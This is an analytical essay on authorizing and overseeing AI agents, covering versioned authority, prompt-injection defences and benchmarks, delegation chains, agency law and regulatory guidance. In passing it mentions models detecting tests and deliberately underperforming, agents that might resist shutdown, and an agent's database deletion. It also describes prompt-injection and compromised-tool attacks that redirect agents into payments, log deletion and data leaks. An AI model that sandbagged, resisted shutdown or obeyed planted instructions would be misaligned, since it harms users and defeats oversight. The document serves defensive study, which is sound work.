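In Shajari's design, the principal sets the maximum authority the agent can ever have. The agent's effective authority is the part of that maximum that current evidence justifies. It covers permitted actions, spending limits, required human approvals and how independently the agent may work.

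The evidence might be a test of the model, a security scan or a report on market conditions. The system checks whether each item is valid, meaning genuine and not expired, and whether it applies to the agent and its surroundings as they are now. For example, a test of a trading agent in calm markets is still genuine after a crash, but it no longer shows that the agent is safe to use.

Evidence that passes both tests can support claims, such as "this model is reliable enough for live trading". A policy then determines what the agent may do given those claims. In simplified notation,

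*A* = *F*(*M*, *X*, *E*, *C*, *P*), with *A* ≤ *M*,

where *A* is the effective authority, *M* the ceiling, *X* the current state of the agent and its surroundings, *E* the evidence that is both valid and applicable, *C* the claims it supports, and *P* the policy. The condition *A* ≤ *M* means that the effective authority is no more permissive than the ceiling in any respect. Good evidence can restore or widen the agent's authority up to the ceiling, but only the principal or someone with governing authority can raise the ceiling.

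The system gives each state of effective authority a version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. The number goes up by one whenever *A* changes in either direction, but stays the same if the system recalculates *A* and gets the same result. Every approved action carries the number under which the system approved it, and the enforcement point rejects the action if that number is out of date.

### A trade approved under version 41

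Shajari illustrates this with a queued trade. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000 and the system approves one for $8,000. The order waits in a queue until a program called a worker sends it to the broker. During the wait, the market becomes more volatile than in any of the agent's tests. The tests no longer apply, so the policy cuts the limit to $1,000. The amounts here are invented.

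| Time | Event | Order limit | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | System approves the $8,000 order and queues it | $10,000 | 41 |
| 10:00:02 | Market leaves the tested range | $1,000 | 42 |
| 10:00:03 | Enforcement point compares 41 with 42 and rejects the order | $1,000 | 42 |

Nobody edited a policy, revoked a token or changed the agent. A system that cancelled approvals only when someone changed a permission would have let the order through.

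After a rejection, the agent can ask again under version 42 if the policy allows it, though an $8,000 order would now exceed the limit. A queued $500 order would also be rejected, even though it is under the new limit, because Shajari's prototype keeps one version number for all of an agent's authority. Changing the agent's trading limit would therefore invalidate its unrelated approvals too. Separate version numbers for each kind of work would avoid some of this disruption, but the system would have to correctly identify which approvals each change affected.

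Some approvals become outdated without any change in the agent's general authority. Suppose the $8,000 order needed clearance from a compliance officer, who then withdraws that clearance. The $10,000 limit has not changed, so the version number stays the same. Shajari proposes a second number for such cases but has not built it into the prototype.

A smaller gap remains after the comparison. The version may change after the worker confirms that it is current but before an outside broker accepts the order. A database can close this gap by checking the version and changing the record in a single transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. An outside broker would have to take part in the check, but an ordinary broker can't interpret the version number.

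### Scenario tests in simulated trading

The prototype adds these controls to an open-source AI trading project and connects that project to a simulated broker. Shajari reports results from 48 tests of trading scenarios and 25 of the underlying mechanism.

In the market scenario, the principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy initially allowed live orders of up to $10,000. When market conditions moved outside those covered by the evidence, the system cut the limit to $1,000, removed permission for live trading and required human approval. It restored the agent's authority when normal conditions returned. Given the same evidence, a more permissive policy set the limit at $5,000 and still allowed live trading. An agent's authority therefore depends on how much risk someone decides to accept as well as on the evidence.

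Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme did not. In the test of an outdated approval, which used versions 1 and 2, the enforcement point rejected the old approval and the simulated broker received no call.

These tests show that the software follows its rules when a tester supplies the change, but not how quickly a real monitoring system would detect a market crash or a compromised tool. The version number stays the same until the change is detected. Shajari did not test a real broker, another industry, an agent that learns during use or a competing authorization system. Shajari designed both the framework and the tests, and has applied for patents on related ideas.

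Recalculating authority took an average of 3.6 millionths of a second, and comparing version numbers took 0.08 millionths. At that rate, 1,000 recalculations would take less than four thousandths of a second. The measurements come from a separate security-operations setup and exclude time spent on the network, storage and collecting evidence, which would probably take much longer.

An attacker who can generate false warnings could also keep reducing an agent's authority and cancelling its pending work. Shajari suggests acting at once on strong warnings, such as proof that someone has tampered with the software, and requiring corroboration for ambiguous ones, but has not tested this defence.

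### Experiments with tool-using agents

Other researchers have tested enforcement on agents under attack. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and encounters text planted to redirect it. They report how often the attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced an influential system of this kind. The system checks every tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, such as a rule that messages may go only to Alice, and blocks any call that no rule allows. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with an agent running on GPT-4o, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

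Progent slightly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that in Progent's revised evaluation, the agent completed 76.3% of tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it, a difference of about three tasks in 97. Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with Progent (61.3%) than without it (54.0%), because the attacks diverted it less often.

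A newer paper, *Bounded Agents* (2026), compared Progent with its own system, which also tracks what an agent did earlier in the session. The comparison used Claude Haiku 4.5 and human-written rules. Neither system let any attack succeed. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks with Progent and 58.8% with the new system.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) came closer to Hardy's capabilities. Its system issues a short-lived signed token for each approved action, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. The system also checks where important details came from. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in an untrusted document, but allows it if the user also named the recipient. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no attacks succeeded on either of two benchmarks, AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks).

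If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), or about 0.3% for 949 attempts. The estimate applies only to similar attacks, and an attacker who knew the rules might do better.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, addressed this in *Sapien* by assuming that an outsider completely controlled the agent, then checking whether each policy would permit any successful attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where a simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many. Agents restricted by the policies completed at most a few percent fewer tasks than unrestricted ones.

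Progent's 1.0% and Sapien's 5–7% measure different things. An attack succeeded in Progent's test only if it fooled the model and the policy permitted it. Sapien's figure is for a model that has already been fooled. For example, if a model follows 10% of planted instructions and the policy would permit 6% of attacks, about 0.6% succeed, provided the two failures are independent. Zhou and Zhang recommend measuring both what agents do and what unauthorized effects the system would still allow.

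### When the model already resists the attack

Better models make part of this protection redundant. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 combinations of banking tasks and attacks. Neither model carried out any of the attacks, even without protection. A strict list of approved actions reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

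This is good evidence against badly fitted rules but weaker evidence against checking. With only 20 trials per model, the true success rate could have been as high as 14%. The models also proposed seven tool calls that served the attacker, which the gateway blocked. Outside attacks are only one source of harm, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

Checks can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small pieces of ordinary code to compare each proposed action with the database before it ran. Agents then completed more tasks, because a wrong change could otherwise corrupt the data unnoticed and make the rest of the task impossible.

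The delay depends largely on whether the system uses a model. Progent compares each tool call with its rules without using a model, but it uses one after each call to check whether the rules need updating, and again to write any update. If each model request takes three seconds, checking for updates would alone add a minute to a task with 20 tool calls, while a system that wrote its rules once at the start would add three seconds.

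### Who writes the rules

Zhou and Zhang divide research on agent access control into four areas: writing policies, identifying agents and limiting what they delegate, enforcing rules on actions, and controlling where information flows. They classify Progent under enforcement, but it also depends heavily on policy writing, because even perfect enforcement permits anything a bad rule allows.

In AgentCap, developers write the rules, and a program checks them for conflicts before anyone uses them. In the banking policy, the program found a permission that other rules made impossible for any agent to obtain. Such a program can find contradictions and dangerous combinations, but it can't detect whether a developer has trusted the wrong source.

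People cannot write a new policy for every request to a general-purpose assistant. An assistant that handles both refunds and email summaries needs permission to send money for the first task but not the second. Progent and Sapien therefore have a language model write rules for each task.

Sapien's model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email cannot influence it. The policy can still refer to information the agent will learn later. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the transaction history before sending money, and allow only a recipient and amount found there. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in after the agent has fetched the list.

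Progent's model also updates the rules during the task, using text that may contain an attack. To limit the danger, Progent runs each new version through a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything that another forbids. If *P* is the current policy, *P*′ is the proposed one and *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

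*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An update that would add permissions needs approval. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed it, so a person could review them without facing a prompt for every action. However, the main result, a 1.0% attack success rate, comes from a setting that approved every addition automatically, so it measures how good the model's rules were without a careful approver. When people reviewed the initial rules and every addition, no attacks succeeded, but people reviewing real work may become careless.

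Both systems depend on how clearly the user states the request. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request produces a broad policy and that Sapien will not stop an agent from deleting the wrong file if the user named that file by mistake.

Translating an existing written policy is no easier. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into automatic checks and tested them with two open models. On messaging tasks, attacks succeeded 59–70.5% of the time without the checks, and no malicious call ran with them. But on travel tasks, an attacker added a false calendar event with each model because the automatic rule was weaker than the written rule. In another case, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had given, and the written policy did not forbid this. The benchmark's score also missed some damage, including deletions ordered by the attacker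 in nine tests.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured how much including the policy in an agent's instructions reduces violations. Without the policy, agents broke it in more than 98% of test episodes designed to provoke a violation. Including it greatly reduced violations, but a substantial number remained. A separate model trained to guard the agent did better, though it refused about 6–7.5% of legitimate requests.

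### When one agent delegates to another

An agent that hands part of its task to another agent should not be able to hand over more authority than it has. AgentCap enforces this rule by giving the second agent a token for the same action and resource, with a budget no larger and an expiry time no later than the first agent's. These limits do not help if an agent is compromised after delegating the work.

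*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes a model for authorizing requests that pass through a chain of agents. Suppose a user delegates a task to agent A, which delegates part of it to B, which delegates to C. If an attacker then takes control of A, C may carry out the attacker's request even though C's credential is still genuine and unexpired. Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to accept C's token must ignore A and B. Under the proposed model, the service would consider the security of every party in the chain that matters to the request.

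If *Dᵢ* is the authority that agent *i* received and *Eᵢ*(*t*) is what it may use at time *t*, the rule is

*Eᵢ*(*t*) ⊆ *Dᵢ*.

A warning about A can reduce what C may use without cancelling C's credential. If C reads a malicious document, the system also reassesses what A and B may do with C's results. The restrictions apply only to the affected branch of the work, and the system may move some operations into a sandbox. If required security information is missing or outdated, the system denies the request.

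Khan and Syed support the model with worked examples and stated security properties, but leave its evaluation to future work. The model also relies on other software to detect a compromise, and some failures in a chain of agents produce no warning. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how a small misunderstanding can spread when each agent passes on any instruction that does not trigger its safety filters.

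### Whether a good record earns an exemption

People have limited time to supervise agents, and watching a reliable agent as closely as an unreliable one wastes it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that trust in an agent should match its actual abilities and that supervision should adapt to the task. An agent that has drafted thousands of emails well may need little supervision to draft another, but the paper recommends stricter limits on sending one, because sending is irreversible.

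AgentCap shows how trust can rise and fall in practice. Each agent has a score *t* between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. A normal outcome changes it to

*t* + 0.01(1 − *t*),

and a suspicious one changes it to 0.7*t*. After one suspicious outcome the score falls to 0.56, after two to 0.392 and after three to 0.274. At that point the system revokes all the agent's permissions and confines it to a sandbox.

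In AgentCap's sample banking policy, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. By the formula, an agent that fell to 0.56 would need 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8. A refused request also counts as suspicious, so if a false alarm lowered the score and the agent then asked twice to make a legitimate payment, the two refusals would put it in the sandbox. Scoring this strict responds quickly to an attack, but it can also shut down an agent because of one mistake by the checker.

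An AgentCap agent's record affects what the checks allow, but even a perfect score does not exempt the agent from them. The gateway still verifies a token for every call, and the system still checks the source of a payment's recipient.

Suppose again that an agent has completed 10,000 database cleanups without an error. By the same 3/*n* calculation, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or one or two errors an hour at 5,000 actions an hour. That record would be good enough for actions a company can easily undo, but not for changes to a production database with no backup.

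The calculation also assumes that the next cleanup resembles the last 10,000, which may be false if the company has changed the model, its instructions or its tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that language models can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording and that succeeding under given conditions is different from succeeding consistently. Even an unchanged agent can face new conditions, like the trading agent in a market crash.

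Shajari treats such changes as a reason to examine the evidence again. If an agent learns from experience and rewrites its own memory and procedures, its earlier tests are still genuine records, but only of the old version. The company could suspend the agent's most dangerous permissions until it passes new tests, or keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies. If the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of learning, the company might leave the permissions unchanged. In all of these cases, a record of analysing shares well would not justify letting the agent borrow money to buy them.

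The company also needs to know that the record reflects ordinary behaviour. Simulated trading doesn't show how an agent copes when a large order moves the real price. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites experiments in which models detected that they were being tested, or deliberately performed worse than they could. Shajari acknowledges that even genuine, current evidence could overstate how well such an agent behaves in use, and offers no solution in the present design.

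The case for relaxing checks on an agent with a good record is strongest when a company keeps the same model and tools, gives the agent a narrow and reversible task, and collects the record through software the agent can't alter. Under those conditions, the company can reasonably drop most human approvals and raise the agent's limits. Dropping the automatic checks would save very little time, and without logs the company might not learn that the agent could no longer be trusted until it had done damage.

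## What law and standards ask of human and software agents

Companies that delegate work to AI agents can look to much older rules for delegating to people. In the United States, these rules come mainly from the common law of agency, which judges developed by deciding disputes about employees, brokers and others who act for someone else. The standard summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts rely on although it is not a statute. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains many of its main sections. DeMott finds in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the rules differ little from state to state.

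### Duties of a person who acts for another

Under section 1.01, agency arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf "and subject to the principal's control". Supervision is therefore part of the definition. DeMott explains that a principal can give new instructions or end the agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract. An employee would misunderstand the arrangement if she refused to show her company what she had done because it had already authorized her to do it.

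Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within her actual authority and to follow lawful instructions. If she exceeds that authority and the principal loses money, she may have to cover the loss. Under section 2.01, she has actual authority only if she reasonably believes, "at the time of taking action", that the principal wants her to act. Her authority ends under section 3.09 once she should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree.

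Suppose a purchasing manager has permission to pay a supplier in advance and then learns that the supplier is about to go bankrupt. Nobody has revoked her permission, but under the law she should realize that the company no longer wants her to make the payment and that the approval has lapsed. Shajari's version numbers are an attempt to let software detect lapsed approvals too.

Delegation also creates duties to disclose information and keep records. Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's work. Section 8.12 requires the agent to keep accounts of money and property received or paid out for the principal, and to give the principal those accounts. A Maine statute imposes a similar duty on people who hold a power of attorney. For example, a daughter who uses one to pay her father's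 bills must record every receipt, payment and transaction she makes for him.

Even a chief executive's authority does not remove these duties. DeMott describes a 2016 case, *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!*, in which a Delaware court held that Yahoo's chief executive may have breached her duties to the company. She had allegedly failed to follow the board's directions on hiring a second-in-command and withheld information about changes to his pay.

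DeMott notes that a principal and agent may agree to change the agent's duties of performance, which include keeping accounts. For example, a company could exempt its staff from keeping receipts under $20. But the company has to choose to grant that exemption, because the authority to spend money does not automatically include it.

The law is stricter about consent to disloyal conduct, such as an employee buying supplies for her employer from a firm she owns. Under section 8.06, the principal's consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith, discloses the material facts and deals fairly. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The section covers only consent to disloyal conduct, but many of the approval prompts that coding agents send would fail its test, because a one-line command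 rarely gives the user the material facts.

Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only if she has authority to do so, and she is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt (2025) adds in *Governing AI Agents* that an emergency can sometimes justify an appointment when she can't reach the principal. The subagent owes duties to both the agent and the principal, so the principal can also hold each new person in the chain to account.

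### How far the duties carry over to software

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Section 1.04 limits the role to people, organizations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. A comment to that section treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The software can't agree to serve anyone and owes no duties.

People who use an AI agent keep their own duties. If an accountant has an agent pay a client's bills, she still has to account to the client for the money, and she will need a reliable log to do it. Calling the software a mere tool makes her responsible for what it did and does not exempt her from inspection.

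Outsiders also keep their main protection, which is the principal's liability for harm from the agent's dealings. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that nobody could trust agents if principals could take the profits from those dealings and refuse to pay for the harm. But another protection is weaker when the agent is software. The law treats a human agent as guaranteeing her own authority, so a supplier who relies on her false claim of authority may be able to sue her. Software has no money to honour such a guarantee, so a supplier dealing with a company's AI agent has more reason to ask for proof that the company authorized the particular order.

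A larger difficulty is that legal duties work partly because people care about the consequences of breaking them. Kolt divides the usual methods of controlling human agents into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and finds that all three fit software poorly. A bonus doesn't motivate a program, and the threat of dismissal, prison or disgrace doesn't deter it. Developers might try to make a program want money, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

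Disclosure is difficult too. Kolt points out that a duty to report what an agent knows, or should know, depends on someone being able to determine what it knows, which is an unsolved scientific problem for AI models.

Shajari applies a similar argument to companies, which can give employees broad permissions because other things also restrain them. An employee who is able and formally allowed to do something may still hold back because it would be wrong in the circumstances or because she ought to ask someone first. Her training, her supervisor and her fear of losing her job all influence her. When a company gives software the same permissions, it removes many of these restraints and may not notice that it relied on them.

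Some of the checks on human workers can be rebuilt in software. Shajari suggests implementing separation of duties as an independent approval, written procedures as policies that a program enforces, and a supervisor's intervention as a request for human authorization. Professional responsibility and concern for a career have no software equivalent.

Shajari argues this without measuring how often these restraints stop employees from doing harm. The argument may also underrate what training can do for a model. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats AI agents as "fundamentally software" but proposes building duties of loyalty into their design. A model trained this way might well decline to act against its user's interests. But Anthropic's replays showed how quickly the effect of a reminder can fade. A company can't assume that trained caution will hold in every situation, and if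 the caution fails, the company has no penalty to fall back on.

### Lighter, equal or heavier checks

The best reason for checking software less than employees is that software has no obvious motive to cheat. Companies audit expense claims largely because some people pad them. An AI agent has no bank account of its own, and Kolt quotes the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin's remark that computers "do not embezzle". A company can also test an agent thousands of times on copies of its systems before trusting it, which it can't do with a new employee. And since the company will often have to pay for the agent's mistakes, it has good reason to decide for itself how much checking is worthwhile. Too much checking would defeat the purpose of delegating. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the oddity of asking people to monitor systems designed to outperform them.

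This is a sound argument against checks that exist only to catch greed. But Radin wrote decades before modern AI agents, and Kolt refers to growing evidence that some models pursue something like self-interest. Kolt also thinks the trouble with AI agents is often incompetence, not disloyalty. PocketOS lost its database without any disloyalty, and a prompt injection attack exploits an agent's willingness to follow instructions. The company also does not bear all the harm, since PocketOS's customers suffered too.

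One argument for equal treatment is that a deleted database does the same damage whoever deletes it. Bucci and Lu, who favour equal conditions, add that an automated system can only exercise authority that a principal grants it. Equal rules are also harder to evade. If a company requires a second approval when an engineer deletes a database but not when her agent does, an engineer in a hurry will ask the agent. If it requires approval only for the agent, she can copy the agent's command and run it herself. Rule 15c3-5 avoids this problem by applying the same tests to orders from people and programs.

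Identical checks may not give equal protection, though. When the administrator in the Azure example types a reason for needing a role, her employer can later hold it against her. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything and loses nothing if the reason is false. To get the same protection against a mistaken deletion, a company might ask a person for a reason but restrict an agent to test databases.

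The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, quoted by Kolt, wrote that an agent's legal duties replace supervision in advance with deterrence, much as the law punishes bank robbers instead of requiring "pat-down searches of everyone entering banks". Deterrence works there because most visitors to a bank don't want to go to prison. A bank would have much more reason to search visitors who didn't fear punishment. By the same reasoning, those who favour heavier checks can argue that a company should do more to prevent an AI agent's harmful actions, because punishing the agent afterwards achieves nothing.

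Scale is another reason. An employee's bad judgement usually affects only her own work, whereas a company can run a thousand copies of one agent, all with the same weakness.

The law might be able to deter the software too. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding human principals liable will not be enough, and that the law will need the option of holding AI agents accountable. If that worked, it would restore some deterrence and weaken the case for heavier checks. However, this argument depends on AI agents pursuing goals in ways their principals can't predict, which is a reason to check them closely. For now it is easier to deter the people behind the software, because developers care about their reputations and companies that use agents care about lawsuits.

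The arguments for lighter and heavier checks are partly compatible because they concern different checks. An agent that has no use for money and fears no penalty may not need an audit for padded expenses, but it may still need software that blocks dangerous commands. The fact that penalties do not deter an agent does not by itself justify having a person approve more of its actions. Tired approvers miss most dangerous commands, so extra approval requests could add very little protection.

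### What the written rules require

Three of the documents that bear on AI agents at work are advisory. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that the US standards agency issued for comment, and *Back to the Future* is a later post from the agency that draws on the replies. Cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote the third, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). Two other documents are binding: the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle card data, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

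| Document | Binding? | Names AI agents? | Exemption because a principal delegated authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | No, a draft | Yes | None |
| NIST's post | No | Yes | None |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | No | Yes | None |
| PCI DSS, version 4.0.1 | Yes, by contract | No | None, but automated accounts can skip multifactor login |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by law | No | None |

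### NIST's draft and post

Booth and colleagues mostly pose questions. They ask how a company can apply least privilege to an agent whose actions it can't fully predict, whether permissions should change when the agent gains new tools, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. They also ask how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its work, and how to keep tamper-evident records of its actions and intentions.

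The planned project would explore ways to tell agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and trace where its instructions and data came from. It would at first cover only agents inside companies, not unknown agents from outside. The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The project should result in a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

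*Back to the Future*, a post by NIST staff, gives firmer advice. It recommends giving each agent a separate identity, with narrow, short-lived credentials. Developers often start an agent for a single job and stop it afterwards, but give it a key that keeps working for months. The post also warns against running an agent under the user's account on her computer, because the agent then has all her permissions.

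The post compares agents' constant requests for human approval to MFA bombing, an attack in which someone who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim accepts one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can teach its user to do the same, even without an attacker. Agents can also ask users for information during a task, and NIST's staff warn that they might ask for a password. If the user supplies it, the agent can impersonate her, so a human check can end up giving the agent more power.

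The post mentions one way to reduce the number of requests, "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. It does not suggest that an agent with an approved plan should be exempt from other checks.

### The allied agencies' guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go furthest towards heavier checks. They advise organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The partners include the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026).

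One of their invented examples is close to the central question of whether agents should be exempt from checks. A company lets an agent manage purchases and gives it wide access to its finances, email and contracts, but checks the agent's permissions only at installation. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert sounds, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

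The agencies recommend checking identity and permission again for every request, through one central decision point. The agent should supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before each privileged call, but an administrator following the Azure routine can activate a role once and use it until it expires. The guidance is stricter with software partly because, as the agencies observe, controls designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents. The agencies still want companies to manage these risks within their existing security programmes.

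They recommend human approval before high-impact actions, such as deleting logs, and say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. In one example, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it installs the patch and destroys the evidence.

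Some of this advice would be hard to follow. The agencies' list of actions that may need approval includes "network egress" (connections from the company's network to the outside). A coding agent may make many such connections an hour to download software, so approving each one would quickly lead to consent fatigue. A company could follow the spirit of the advice by listing safe destinations in advance and requiring approval only for new ones.

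The guidance allows checks to change with experience. Companies can give an agent more independence in stages and withdraw it after a failure. But the agencies also call for continued monitoring, and their advice contains no exemption for agents that somebody senior has authorized.

### Payment-card rules

Card companies and banks enforce PCI DSS through their contracts with businesses, though it is not a law. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, has rules for "application and system accounts", its name for automated accounts. Businesses must give these accounts only the access they need and review that access periodically. They must not write the accounts' passwords into scripts or source code, and must change the passwords on a schedule based on risk. These rules became compulsory on 31 March 2025.

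The standard also allows a person to log in to such an account only in exceptional circumstances, for a limited time, with a documented reason and management's approval. The business must confirm who the person is and be able to trace every action to them. These rules prevent an employee from using a program's account to avoid her own checks.

The one express exemption for software concerns multifactor authentication. Anyone who connects to the systems that hold card data must generally use it, but application and system accounts performing automated functions need not. The exemption is based on how the accounts work, not on who delegated authority to them. It covers only the login, so the rules on least privilege and passwords still apply.

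The standard's division between people and automated functions predates the widespread use of AI agents. An agent that reads a complaint, decides on a refund and issues it would presumably count as an automated function, although it makes choices that businesses once left to employees. It could then skip the second factor required of employees, even though its behaviour is much less predictable than a fixed script's. A business that relied on this exemption would comply with the standard, but it would need another protection against a stolen token, such as Okta's address check.

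### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and its rules on logging and human oversight apply to those it classes as "high-risk". These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in critical infrastructure. The Act does not treat agents as a separate category, but an agent that did such work could fall under these rules. An agent that repairs code or reconciles accounts usually would not.

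Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Under articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply and use the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Kolt points out that article 72 also requires the supplier to monitor the system after it goes on sale.

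Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. It comes closest to doing so for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule applies the two-key principle that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended to a case where a mistake could lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

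The Act exempts some systems in the listed fields from the high-risk rules, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task and do not significantly affect a decision. A system that sorts job applications by date might qualify, but one that profiles the applicants would not. The exemption depends on what the system does, and an employer could not obtain it by giving the system more authority.

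As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for systems built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. A company should check whether the postponement covers its system before relying on the original dates.
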